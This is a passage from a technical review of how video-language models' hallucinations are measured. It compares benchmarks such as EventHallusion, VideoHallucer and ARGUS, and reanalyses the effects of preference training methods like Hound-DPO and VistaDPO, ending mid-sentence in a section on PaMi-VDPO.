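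One question is whether a person or a cat is using the mousetrap in a video, and the answer, unexpectedly, is the cat. Gao and colleagues also rewrite each yes/no question so that the correct answer flips, and move the correct option around in multiple-choice questions. They report inconsistency separately, as a "bias score", rather than requiring a model to get all the versions right, as *VideoHallucer* does.

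GPT-4o-mini marks the answers, prompted to act as a "professional homework grading tool". It receives the question, the standard answer and the model's answer but not the video, so, as in ordinary correctness tests, it cannot check the answer against what the video shows. For short answers about identity or species, its instructions are to accept an answer with the right core identity "even if descriptive adjectives differ". If the standard answer is a white dog, "a black dog" could pass, although the wrong colour is a hallucination about an object.

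The problem is worse for models that reason before answering. On yes/no and multiple-choice questions, which make up about 70% of the test, GPT-4o-mini extracts the final choice from the model's text and grades only that. Gao and colleagues print one such response to the mousetrap question. The model correctly chose the cat, but its reasoning also included the claims that the cat was holding "a piece of cheese or a treat" and that it might already have caught a mouse and be about to eat it. The extraction step keeps only "A cat", so the cheese can't affect the score, whether or not it appears in the video.

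Gao and colleagues used HAVEN to test a form of preference training. They taught LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO to reason step by step, then trained it with DPO on about 3,000 pairs in which people had corrected hallucinated steps in the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose from 45.25% to 52.90%. Prompting alone, which asked the original model to reason, raised it to 49.56%.

The DPO stage was meant to remove invented details from the model's reasoning, but for most questions the grader never sees that reasoning. The model may well hallucinate less, though the evidence for this is an increase in correct final answers. A hallucination benchmark should make it unnecessary to infer reduced hallucination from correct answers.

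The breakdown also suggests that the model learned something narrower than how to perceive video more accurately. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 40.8% on questions about events that conflict with the video, where the right response is often to say that there is no answer. On the questions that test ability, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 37.2% for scenes and from 41.0% to 34.6% for events. Declining to answer more often would explain much of the increase on the conflicting questions, and declining a question that has no answer does prevent a false statement.

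A model's accuracy can also improve while its consistency gets worse. Step-by-step prompting raised LLaMA-VID's accuracy slightly, from 45.3% to 46.1%, but its bias score on yes/no questions worsened from 52.2% to 65.7%. Gao and colleagues count the accuracy gain as a reduction in hallucination, but the worse bias score makes that conclusion less certain.

### Recognising a false claim and volunteering one

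Most of the results so far come from questions that state the claim being tested. *EventHallusion* also has models describe some of the same videos freely, and the scores on the two tasks are very different.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4V | 76.5% | 14.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 64.8% | 6.3% |
| VILA | 63.3% | 18.5% |

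GPT-4V scores close to Gemini 1.5 Pro on the questions but far below it on the descriptions. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scores slightly higher than VILA on one task and much lower on the other.

The score in the second column is closer to a measure of correctness about one event than to a hallucination rate. GPT-4o judges each description by comparing it with a short statement of what happened, again without the video. For videos with a rare event throughout, it is instructed to consider only the event and to ignore objects, environment and atmosphere. If the reference says that a woman falls off her paddle board, a description that includes the fall should pass even if it invents a dog watching from the shore. A description that mentions only her paddling would probably fail, although everything in it is true.

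*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) still combines the two tasks into an overall score, weighted by the number of items (409 yes/no questions and 302 descriptions). It evaluates the descriptions with a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. Under the same weighting, GPT-4o's original results would give an overall score of 73.3%, even though its scores on the two tasks differ by 44 points.

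Wang and colleagues give two good reasons to prefer yes/no questions: scores for free descriptions vary with the prompt and the length of the text, and a language model acting as judge can also hallucinate. They report that results on their questions correlate positively with results from caption-based methods. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that *VidHal* tests whether models identify false content in supplied captions, not whether they produce it. They defend it as a proxy because earlier methods that improved scores on recognition tests also tended to reduce hallucination in free text.

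That defence relies on a general tendency, and individual models can differ greatly from it. Gong and colleagues tested five systems on several benchmarks. EVA had the highest accuracy on CG-Bench, a question-answering test on long videos, at 40.2%, and the highest score on the basic questions in *VideoHallucer*, at 88.3%. But it answered only 45.8% of the hallucinated questions correctly, and its pair score of 39.1% was the lowest of the five. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest pair score, 49.6%, although it scored eight points below EVA on CG-Bench.

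On this evidence, EVA is the most accurate of the five systems and also the most prone to one kind of hallucination, agreeing with false claims in questions. It did better on *ARGUS* (2025), which measures hallucination in descriptions that models write themselves. EVA had the second-lowest hallucination cost there, meaning that it made fewer or less serious false claims than three of the other systems.

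## Hound-DPO retested on VideoHallucer and EventHallusion

LLaVA-Hound-DPO was released with accuracy scores but no hallucination rate. Huang and colleagues later tested its training method, which they call Hound-DPO, on both correctness and hallucination benchmarks as a baseline for their own method, VistaDPO. They report results for two video models, Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA. In the table, the first four rows are GPT-judged correctness scores and the last three come from hallucination benchmarks. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

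| Test | Video-LLaVA | With Hound-DPO | PLLaVA | With Hound-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 71.8 | 80.7 | 76.6 | 82.3 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 59.0 | 70.2 | 62.0 | 73.1 |
| TGIF-QA | 48.4 | 61.4 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 45.3 | 40.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| *VideoHallucer*, both questions in a pair | 17.8 | 29.5 | 38.1 | 36.2 |
| *EventHallusion*, yes/no questions | 45.9 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 45.7 |
| *EventHallusion*, descriptions | 7.6 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 |

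Hound-DPO raised the MSRVTT-QA scores of Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA by about 11 points each. If these gains reflected less hallucination, both models should also have improved on the hallucination benchmarks. On VideoHallucer, Video-LLaVA gained 11.7 points but PLLaVA lost 1.9. On the yes/no questions in EventHallusion, Video-LLaVA lost 12.6 points and PLLaVA lost 14.9. PLLaVA's loss on VideoHallucer was 19 pairs out of 1,000 and could be chance, but the losses on EventHallusion are too large to be chance.

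The correctness scores are not all consistent with each other either. On ActivityNet-QA, which has longer clips and human-written questions, Video-LLaVA lost 4.4 points and PLLaVA lost 1.6. On the caption-based test that Zhang and colleagues built for LLaVA-Hound, which includes videos from the same collection, Video-LLaVA scored 41.35% and LLaVA-Hound-DPO scored 76.62%. The 35-point lead on this test became a deficit on ActivityNet-QA, which suggests that much of the lead came from training on similar questions and captions.

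Huang and colleagues also tested Hound-DPO on MVBench, a set of 4,000 multiple-choice questions. With Hound-DPO, Video-LLaVA rose from 43.0% to 43.3% and PLLaVA fell from 46.6% to 45.3%. MVBench focuses on changes over time, so it may miss real gains elsewhere. But part of the improvement on the open-ended tests may come from answers that a GPT judge is more likely to accept.

### What the comparison covers

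The Video-LLaVA results reflect caption training and SFT as well as DPO. The scores of 80.7%, 70.2% and 61.4% match those Zhang and colleagues published for LLaVA-Hound-DPO, which went through caption training and SFT before DPO. On MSRVTT-QA, the SFT model did no better than Video-LLaVA, so the whole gain came from DPO. On the other two datasets, caption training and SFT contributed about 40% of the gain.

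The hallucination scores can't be divided in this way because Huang and colleagues give none for the SFT model. If they tested the released LLaVA-Hound-DPO, as the matching accuracies suggest, some or all of the change on *VideoHallucer* could come from the earlier training stages. PLLaVA is a better test of DPO's own effect, since LLaVA-Hound was built on Video-LLaVA and Huang and colleagues presumably applied Hound-DPO to PLLaVA themselves. However, the answers in the Hound preference pairs came from LLaVA-Hound-SFT, so PLLaVA would have learned from another model's mistakes instead of its own.

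Huang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own system. Tuning can matter a good deal: when Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, LLaVA-Hound-DPO lost 5 to 7 points on each of the three caption-based sets they checked.

The scores for the untrained models match those published with the benchmarks, so Huang and colleagues may have copied them and run only the trained versions. Any difference in prompts or in the number of frames would then look like an effect of training. *EventHallusion* reports that two models answered more accurately when given more frames, up to a point. But its scores would also match if Huang and colleagues had rerun the test exactly, because the open models were set to always pick the most likely token.

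### Fewer yeses on VideoHallucer

On *VideoHallucer*, Hound-DPO lowered both models' scores on the basic questions, whose answer is "yes", and raised their scores on the hallucinated questions, whose answer is "no". Answering "no" more often could produce both changes, so their direction alone doesn't show whether the models also became better at telling true claims from false ones.

A simple measure of this is

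discrimination = % of basic questions right + % of hallucinated questions right − 100

If every reply is a yes or a no, this score equals the percentage of true claims that get a yes minus the percentage of false claims that do. A model whose replies don't depend on the video scores 0 on average, however often it replies yes, and a perfect model scores 100.

| Model | Basic questions | Hallucinated questions | Discrimination | Share of answers that are yes |
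|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1% | 20.3% | 15.4 | 87.4% |
| With Hound-DPO | 83.4% | 43.0% | 26.4 | 70.2% |
| PLLaVA | 75.1% | 55.5% | 30.6 | 59.8% |
| With Hound-DPO | 69.3% | 58.1% | 27.4 | 55.6% |

By this measure, Hound-DPO made Video-LLaVA better at separating true claims from false ones. PLLaVA became slightly worse, though its 3.2-point drop is again small enough to be due to chance.

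Even Video-LLaVA's improvement depends on an assumption about how the model answers. The measure above works well if a model either correctly identifies whether a claim is true or guesses. But a model may assign each claim a degree of confidence and answer yes whenever that confidence passes a threshold. With a very low threshold, it accepts nearly everything, and its discrimination score is low even if its confidence is informative. Raising the threshold then raises the score without any improvement in the model's perception.

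Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes/no tests, can separate the two effects. It assumes that confidence follows one bell curve for true claims and another of the same width for false ones. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Before training, Video-LLaVA accepted 95.1% of true claims and 79.7% of false ones, so d′ is 1.65 − 0.83, or 0.82. With Hound-DPO, the shares are 83.4% and 57.0%, and d′ is 0.97 − 0.18, or 0.79.

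On this account, the training changed the model's threshold but not its ability to tell the claims apart. If the original Video-LLaVA had only raised its threshold until it got 83.4% of the basic questions right, it would have got about 44% of the hallucinated ones right, close to the trained model's 43.0%. For PLLaVA, d′ fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

A higher threshold for accepting claims is enough to explain Video-LLaVA's gain on *VideoHallucer*. This doesn't prove that the model learned nothing, because no one has checked whether these models' confidence follows bell curves. The change may still be useful, because the model now accepts a little over half of false claims, down from four in five, and so misleads people less often. But it also rejects about one true claim in six, up from one in twenty.

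### Accidents that the model denies

The change on *EventHallusion* is different. Its yes/no questions come in three groups, and the published percentages imply group sizes of 114, 193 and 102.

| Group | Questions | Usual correct answer | Video-LLaVA | With Hound-DPO | PLLaVA | With Hound-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event throughout | 114 | No | 30.7% | 35.9% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| Common and rare events mixed | 193 | Yes | 57.5% | 15.5% | 58.5% | 24.9% |
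| Ordinary event, misleading question | 102 | No | 41.2% | 63.7% | 81.4% | 83.3% |

The correct answers explain much of the contrast. In one mixed video, a weightlifter loses her grip and falls. The question is whether any accident or anything unexpected happened, and the answer is yes. The other printed mixed examples have the same question and answer. In a misleading item, a man is repairing a bicycle wheel. The question is whether he is riding the bicycle, and the answer is no.

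The labels for rare events are less clear, because one printed example has the answer yes. But ShareGPT4Video tends to answer yes and scores very low on these questions, which suggests that most of the correct answers are no.

A greater tendency to answer no explains at least part of the pattern for Video-LLaVA. With Hound-DPO, it got 29 more questions right in the two groups where the answer is usually no, and 81 fewer in the mixed group. PLLaVA's results are harder to explain this way, since it got 65 fewer mixed questions right but only 4 more in the other two groups. A general shift towards no should have helped it much more on rare events, where more than half of its answers had been wrong.

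The problem therefore seems specific to the question about accidents. The LLaVA-Hound captions used to label the training pairs may be the cause. GPT-4V wrote each caption from ten still frames, and a brief fall can happen between two of them. If a caption describes an uneventful workout, the judge is likely to mark down an answer that correctly mentions a fall, and DPO then trains the model to avoid such answers. No one has tested this explanation.

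The scoring could also be the cause. Zhang and colleagues compare only the first word of each reply with the correct answer. A model that starts with "The weightlifter drops the bar" gets no credit, and preference training can change how a model begins its sentences. This could affect one group more than the others because the wording of the questions differs between groups.

The scores for mixed videos are particularly open to doubt. Huang and colleagues report a score of 12.4% on this group for another model, VideoChat2, while Zhang and colleagues report 47.7%. The two papers agree on its scores for the other groups. Something other than preference training, perhaps the wording of the questions or the handling of replies that are neither yes nor no, can therefore change a score on this group by 35 points. But Huang and colleagues' VistaDPO models score 62.2% on it, so their procedure doesn't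 produce low scores for every model.

The descriptions give little evidence that Hound-DPO made the models worse at noticing these events. With Hound-DPO, Video-LLaVA included the unexpected event in 9.3% of its free descriptions of the mixed videos, up from 7.3%, and PLLaVA did so in 4.1%, up from 3.1%. These are gains of about four and two descriptions out of 193. The models rarely mention the event with or without Hound-DPO, but with it they much more often fail to confirm the event when asked.

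A false denial stated as fact is still a hallucination. Before any preference training, Video-LLaVA's answer to the question about one accident was that the woman "performed her exercise routine smoothly and safely".

Huang and colleagues write that Hound-DPO reduced the models' descriptive ability on *EventHallusion*, but their own table shows higher description scores for both models in every group. They may have meant a different test. The companion test to the GPT-judged question-answering benchmarks rates longer answers out of 5. On that test, Hound-DPO lowered Video-LLaVA's scores for understanding of time from 2.5 to 2.0 and for detail from 2.9 to 2.7, but raised its score for correctness of information from 2.8 to 3.0. PLLaVA's correctness score stayed at 3.2, while its scores for detail, context and consistency fell by 0.1 to 0.2.

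### VistaDPO raises both kinds of score

Huang and colleagues' VistaDPO improved correctness and hallucination scores together, so preference training doesn't have to trade one for the other. On MSRVTT-QA, Video-LLaVA rose from 59.0% to 76.9% and PLLaVA from 62.0% to 80.2%. On *VideoHallucer*, Video-LLaVA rose from 17.8% to 54.3% and PLLaVA from 38.1% to 57.8%. On the yes/no questions in *EventHallusion*, Video-LLaVA rose from 45.9% to 67.2% and PLLaVA from 60.6% to 68.9%. Both models also improved on ActivityNet-QA, where Hound-DPO had lowered their scores.

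The method uses about 7,200 questions on 3,878 videos. For each question, GPT-4 rewrote the known correct answer as the preferred response and wrote two rejected ones, a wrong answer involving something in the video and an answer about something absent from it. For a question about what a person poured into a container, the preferred answer is juice. In one rejected answer, the person pours in the contents of a bag that appears in the video, and in the other, the person covers the container with an umbrella. Doctoral students marked when and where the relevant objects appear.

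Training then compares answers and videos at several levels:

- At the response level, it makes the correct answer more likely than the two wrong ones. Mistakes about things in the video get a weight of 0.7, and unrelated inventions get 0.3.
- At the video and clip levels, it makes the correct answer depend on the right footage, by contrasting the video with an unrelated one and the relevant segment with another segment.
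- At the object level, it contrasts a key frame with a copy in which the relevant object is hidden.

A further term applies to individual tokens, so training can respond to a single wrong word, such as "before" in place of "after". Ordinary DPO compares different answers to the same video, so a model can reduce its loss by learning which answers sound right, without making better use of the video.

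Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives results for Video-LLaVA on *VideoHallucer*, with the discrimination measure added.

| Training | Basic questions | Hallucinated questions | Both correct | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 95.1% | 20.3% | 17.8% | 15.4 |
| Hound-DPO | 83.4% | 43.0% | 29.5% | 26.4 |
| Ordinary DPO on VistaDPO's data | 95.4% | 50.8% | 38.1% | 46.2 |
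| Response level only | 95.8% | 52.3% | 39.8% | 48.1 |
| Response and video levels | 97.2% | 60.1% | 46.6% | 57.3 |
| All levels | 98.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 62.6 |

The data made the largest difference. Ordinary DPO on the VistaDPO preference pairs raised the score on hallucinated questions by 30.5 points without lowering the score on basic ones. It produced more than half of the full method's gain in question pairs answered correctly. A higher threshold for answering yes can't explain this result, because it would also make the model reject more true claims. d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.70 with ordinary DPO on this data, and to 2.47 with the full method.

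Hound-DPO uses the same loss function, so the weaker result probably comes from its preference pairs, though the extra caption training and SFT could also contribute. Hound-DPO's pairs reflect an overall quality score, whereas VistaDPO's rejected answers contain deliberate factual errors about the video, so each pair directly trains the model to avoid a false claim.

The correctness gains may partly reflect familiarity with the test datasets. Huang and colleagues took their training questions from the validation sets of 14 datasets, including MSVD, MSR-VTT and ActivityNet-QA, which they also used to test correctness. The validation sets are separate from the test questions, but the model could still learn how such questions tend to be worded and answered. On MVBench, which they don't list as a source, VistaDPO raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy by 3.3 points and PLLaVA's by 2.7.

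The hallucination gains are uneven too. With VistaDPO, Video-LLaVA's score on misleading questions in *EventHallusion* rose from 41.2% to 95.1%. Its score on the mixed videos rose only from 57.5% to 62.2%, or nine more correct answers out of 193. The model therefore became much better at rejecting false claims but little better at recognising that something unexpected had happened. When asked to describe the videos, it included the key event in 12.1% of cases, up from 7.6%.

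### Videos played backwards

A model can answer many questions about time by relying on the usual order of events. In the carrot clip, a model that has learned how people cook would answer that the carrot was sliced before it went into the pot, even if the model had not followed the action. When the clip is played backwards, the slices rise out of the pot before the carrot becomes whole, so the same answer is wrong.

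Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on the *VideoHallucer* questions about when events occur, which of two events comes first and which lasts longer. They reversed every video and adjusted the answers to fit. Video-LLaVA's scores dropped considerably on all three kinds of question, with and without Hound-DPO, while VistaDPO's dropped only slightly. The main version of VistaDPO was trained with unrelated videos as its contrasting examples, so it had no training on reversed ones.

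The paper shows the drops only in a chart, but they are still good evidence that Hound-DPO's higher accuracy didn't come with a reliable grasp of the order of events. However, reversing a video also makes movement look unnatural, which is why *EventHallusion* criticises an earlier benchmark for reversing frames. An event lasts just as long when the video runs backwards, so a model that loses marks on duration questions is probably having trouble recognising the events in reverse.

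In another test, Huang and colleagues hid parts of the videos and measured the average shift in each model's log-likelihoods. A larger shift suggests that the model's output depends more on what they hid. The shift was 1.86 for Video-LLaVA, 1.26 with Hound-DPO and 3.85 with VistaDPO, or 2.42 with VistaDPO minus its object-level training. The difference between 1.86 and 1.26 is small and may not be meaningful, but it gives no sign that Hound-DPO made the model rely more on the video, even though the model's correctness scores rose on most of the open-ended tests.

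## LLaVA-NeXT-Video captions with and without preference training

Huang and colleagues tested Hound-DPO mainly with questions. The same preference pairs were also used to train another public model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, whose hallucination has been measured more directly. *ARGUS*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, has models describe videos in detail and checks every sentence. LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 59% without DPO and 45% with it. This is good evidence that preference training can reduce hallucination in free text, but the DPO version also left out most of what the videos showed.

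### Grading a description sentence by sentence

The benchmark has 500 videos, 26 seconds long on average, each with a detailed human caption. Most of these captions began as GPT-4o drafts, which people then checked and corrected. GPT-4o is also the judge. It compares a model's description with the human caption, without seeing the video, and labels each sentence as a summary, a visual description or an action. It then gives one of three verdicts:

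- Entailed: the human caption supports the sentence.
- Contradicted: the human caption conflicts with it.
- Undetermined: the human caption neither supports the sentence nor rules it out.

Contradicted and undetermined sentences both count as hallucinations. The judge's instructions make an exception for details that a person would mention only if they were unusual, such as the large size of an airplane.

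Suppose the woman in the carrot clip also adds salt, and the human caption reads: "A wooden board lies on a kitchen counter. A woman slices a carrot on it. She tips the slices into a pot. She adds a pinch of salt." A model's description might be scored as follows.

| Sentence in the description | Type | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone is preparing food in a kitchen." | Summary | Entailed | 0 |
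| "There is a wooden board on the counter." | Visual description | Entailed | 0 |
| "A woman puts carrot slices in a pot." | Action | Entailed | 0 |
| "She slices a carrot." | Action | Entailed, but out of order | 0.1 |
| "A dog watches from the doorway." | Visual description | Undetermined | 1 |

Each pair of supported actions in the wrong order adds 0.1, so the total is 1.1. To compare descriptions of different lengths, *ARGUS* divides the total by the highest cost the description could have had:

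hallucination cost = total cost / [(n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of sentences and d is the number of supported actions. With n = 5 and d = 2, the result is 1.1/3.1, or 35%.

The omission cost reverses the comparison and checks whether the model's description supports each sentence of the human caption. The missing salt adds 1 and the reversed actions add 0.1. The human caption has four sentences, two of which are supported actions, so the omission cost is 1.1/2.1, or 52%. If the model had written only its first two sentences, its hallucination cost would have been zero and its omission cost 75%. The benchmark reports both costs because an empty description would contain no hallucinations.

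Neither cost is a simple share of sentences. The example has a hallucination cost of 35%, although only one of its five sentences is unsupported, because supported actions add very little to the denominator. A description with five true actions in the right order and one invented detail has a hallucination cost of 50%, but the cost falls to 17% if five true static details replace the actions. A model could therefore lower its hallucination cost by describing static details instead of actions, even if it invented just as much.

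The order penalty makes up only about 1% to 4% of the total cost. According to *ARGUS*, weaker models tend to get the actions themselves wrong, which leaves few supported actions to put in the wrong order.

### How far to trust the judge

This method catches the invented dog, which a judge given only the word "carrots" would miss. But it also penalises true details that the human caption leaves out. About two-thirds of the errors across models are undetermined sentences, some of which are true.

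To check the judge, 26 graduate students watched clips alongside its verdict on each sentence and marked whether they agreed. They agreed with an average of 91.26% of the verdicts per clip. Each student reviewed only about 3.5 clips, and seeing the verdicts first may have made them more likely to agree.

The judge and the students disagreed on about 9% of verdicts. In 6.6% of cases, the judge called a visual description a hallucination but the students found it supported by the video. In only 0.8% of cases did the students find a hallucination that the judge had missed. The hallucination costs are therefore probably somewhat too high, especially for models that mention many background details. A model that stopped mentioning such details would score better even if all of them were true.

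The ranking of models depends little on which language model judges them. On a sample of 50 clips, GPT-4o's results correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with those of four other judges. Rewording the description prompt changed the average hallucination costs of four models by at most about 2 points, with standard errors of up to 3 points. LLaVA-NeXT-Video was not among those four, but errors of that size could hardly explain a 14-point difference, particularly over 500 videos.

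### What the DPO version leaves out

The two versions of LLaVA-NeXT-Video seem to differ only in preference training, which makes comparing them cleaner than the retest of Video-LLaVA. The LLaVA project (2024), which developed both, describes the first as an image model with supervised fine-tuning on video data, and the second as a version aligned with AI feedback through DPO. The model card lists 17,000 preference pairs from ShareGPTVideo, the name under which Zhang and colleagues released the LLaVA-Hound data. Both versions have 7 billion parameters.

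LLaVA-NeXT-Video with DPO had the lowest hallucination cost of the 18 open models in *ARGUS*, close to GPT-4o (44%) and not far from the best result, Gemini 2.0 Flash (41%). But its omission cost was 85%, compared with about 60% for Gemini. *ARGUS* suggests that the model often misses important details because it avoids uncertain content.

That explanation assumes that DPO made the model omit more. *ARGUS* plots the omission cost of the version without DPO but doesn't give the number. If it was around 75%, the model hallucinated less after DPO partly because it said less about the video. If it was already around 85%, DPO reduced hallucination without increasing omission, which would be a clear improvement.

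High omission costs are also common among models not described as cautious. Gong and colleagues ran the benchmark on five newer systems and found omission costs between 81.6% and 83.6%, although hallucination costs ranged from 51.2% to 66.2%. The human captions average 477 tokens and the models' descriptions about 234, so even an accurate description of typical length will leave out a lot. An omission cost of 85% is poor, but it isn't by itself evidence that a model has learned to be cautious.

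The lower hallucination cost also has more than one possible explanation. The DPO version may perceive the videos better, write vaguer sentences, or describe fewer background details. *ARGUS* classifies each model's errors but not its supported sentences, so its breakdowns can't show whether the mix of actions and static details changed. Any of these changes would benefit a reader who wants reliable descriptions, but only better perception would be likely to help with other tasks.

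### Missing events in spliced videos

A second benchmark, *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how much LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted without DPO. Lee, Kim and colleagues took 1,000 videos with captions for each event and inserted a clip from another video at the start, middle or end. They also varied how closely the clip resembled the rest of the video, producing 9,000 spliced videos in total. They suspected that models tend to produce a coherent story, and therefore invent events that connect the scenes and leave out events that don't fit.

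A language model splits each description into events and compares them with the annotated ones. The event hallucination rate is the average share of a description's events that are hallucinated, and the event omission rate is the average share of the original video's events that a description leaves out. The benchmark measures omission of the inserted clip separately. It also includes yes/no questions about whether an event occurs in the video, scored in pairs as in *VideoHallucer*. All figures in the table are percentages.

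| Model | Events hallucinated | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted | Question pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, 7B | 52.4 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 29.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 7B | 51.4 | 71.1 | 82.5 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 27.8 | 48.3 | 43.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 22.3 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 22.3 | 20.2 | 33.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 26.3 | 40.1 | 70.3 |
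| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 68.6 |

Lee and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT-Video only without DPO, and it omitted 71.1% of the original events. That figure is uncertain, because a separate test in the same paper gives 52.9% for the model with the same number of frames. The event rate also can't be compared directly with a sentence-level measure to find the effect of DPO, because the two measure different things. Still, these results make it doubtful that preference training caused most of the omission.

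Splicing had a clearer effect on omission than on hallucination. LLaVA-NeXT-Video failed to mention the inserted clip's event 68.4% of the time when it was given the clip alone, and 83.0% of the time when it was given the spliced video. Hallucinated events rose only from 46.3% to 47.9%. The model received just one frame of the clip in the spliced video, compared with eight when it was given the clip alone, so lack of information may explain much of the increase in omissions.

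A hallucination rate does not measure how much a model omits. The two Qwen models hallucinated the same share of events, but the larger one omitted 20.2% of the original events and the smaller one 37.3%. The larger model looks worse when measured by the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated event (73.6%, compared with 67.0% for the smaller model), probably because it described more events.

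### Training that lowers both costs

Preference training doesn't have to increase omission. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in several ways on the same data and tested them on *ARGUS*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a detailed caption from a video and its human captions, then add errors one at a time to make a series of increasingly inaccurate captions. DPO used only the first two captions in each series, which differ by a single error and have nearly the same length and wording. A ranking method used the whole series.

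The table also includes accuracy on VDC, a test in which a language model answers questions about a video using only the description. VDC accuracy is a correctness score for descriptions. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Hallucination cost | Omission cost | VDC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionLM, original | 67.9 | 89.5 | 38.2 |
| With SFT | 71.2 | 87.5 | 37.3 |
| With DPO | 57.0 | 80.6 | 43.6 |
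| With ranking | 56.2 | 78.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 66.4 | 82.0 | 44.3 |
| With SFT | 70.3 | 78.6 | 45.3 |
| With DPO | 68.3 | 78.6 | 45.4 |
| With ranking | 68.1 | 77.2 | 45.3 |

DPO improved all three scores for PerceptionLM, so the model invented less and covered more. This is the result one hopes for from preference training, and caution alone can't explain it.

With DPO, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by 1.1 points and its hallucination cost rose by 1.9. The changes are small, but they fit a simple explanation. Blume and colleagues note that the original model wrote short descriptions, which kept its hallucination cost low and its omission cost high. After training, its descriptions covered more, so they could answer more of the questions, but a larger share of their content was unsupported. The accuracy scores alone do not show that increase.

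SFT is the better comparison for judging what the rejected captions added, because it trains only on good captions. Compared with SFT, DPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination cost by 2.0 points and left its omission cost the same. DPO therefore appears to be a small improvement over SFT, although it appears to trade omission for hallucination when compared with the original model.

These costs can't be compared directly with LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 59% and 45%, because Blume and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o. They report a hallucination cost of 66.4% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while *ARGUS* reports about 55%. That difference is almost as large as the apparent effect of DPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

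Giving a model more of the video can also lower both costs. In a test on 50 videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination cost fell by 10.0 points and its omission cost by 9.7 when it received 64 frames instead of 2. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested FastVid, a method that saves computation by discarding much of a model's visual input. With FastVid, the hallucination cost fell from 55.1% to 51.5%, but the omission cost rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. Discarding visual input is unlikely to improve perception, so the hallucination cost probably fell because the model tried to describe less.

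### Caption length across models

A natural explanation for the DPO version's scores is that it writes shorter captions. *ARGUS* shows each model's average caption length only as the size of a marker on a chart, so it gives no figures for the two versions. Across all 23 models, average caption length has a correlation of 0.32 with hallucination cost and 0.09 with omission cost. With so few models, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.65.

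Because the models also differ in ability, we could learn little from even a precise figure about what happens when training makes one model's answers longer, as it did for the baseline in the ISR-DPO experiments. A strong model may write long captions because it recognises more in the video, which would hide any harm from length, while a weak model may do so by repeating itself and guessing, which would exaggerate the harm.

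A model's hallucination cost could also stay about the same if its captions became twice as long and contained twice as many false statements. To find out how length affects one model, researchers would need to score it at several stages of training and report the number of false sentences as well as the cost.

The same problem affects the link between hallucination and omission. The two have a correlation of 0.65 across models because stronger models tend to do better on both. A given model could still hallucinate less and omit more when it becomes more cautious.

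### Answering correctly and describing wrongly

An example in *ARGUS* shows how a model can answer a question correctly and then hallucinate about the same fact. In the video, a single chameleon moves along a branch, changing from reddish-brown to pink and then to green. LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly confirmed that there was one chameleon when asked about the number. But its description of the video includes a red chameleon, then "another red chameleon", and then a green one. The model seems to have treated the colour changes as cuts to different animals. It would still get full marks on a correctness test that asked how many chameleons appear.

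To see how common this is, the researchers took descriptions of 50 videos, turned each sentence into a true-or-false question and asked the model that had written the sentence to answer it. The correlation between the model's accuracy on these questions and its hallucination cost was −0.48, so higher accuracy went with less hallucination but accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

*ARGUS* reports that LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO had the lowest hallucination cost of any open model on descriptions, but that its pair score of 32.0% on *VideoHallucer* was no better than the 32.5% GPT-4o got on a random subset without seeing the videos.

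The gap also applies to omissions. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 97.0% of the paired questions about whether events occurred, but left 35.1% of the inserted events out of its descriptions. It could therefore probably recognise many of the omitted events when asked.

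## PaMi-VDPO, where hallucination was the training target

Training a model to hallucinate less may not make it answer more questions correctly. In *PaMi-VDPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained video models specifically to hallucinate less, then measured both hallucination and correctness. Their general benchmarks are multiple-choice versions of TempCompass and NExT-QA, plus Video-MME. None of these uses a GPT judge to grade free text, so the results bear on correctness in general rather than on open-ended answers in particular.

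### The same answer with an altered video

Like VistaDPO at its video level, Ding and colleagues keep the answer and change the video. They take a question and its correct answer from existing SFT data, alter the clip, and train the model to find the answer more likely with the original clip than with the altered one. They call this video DPO, or VDPO. With V for the original video, V′ for the altered one and y for the answer, the margin is

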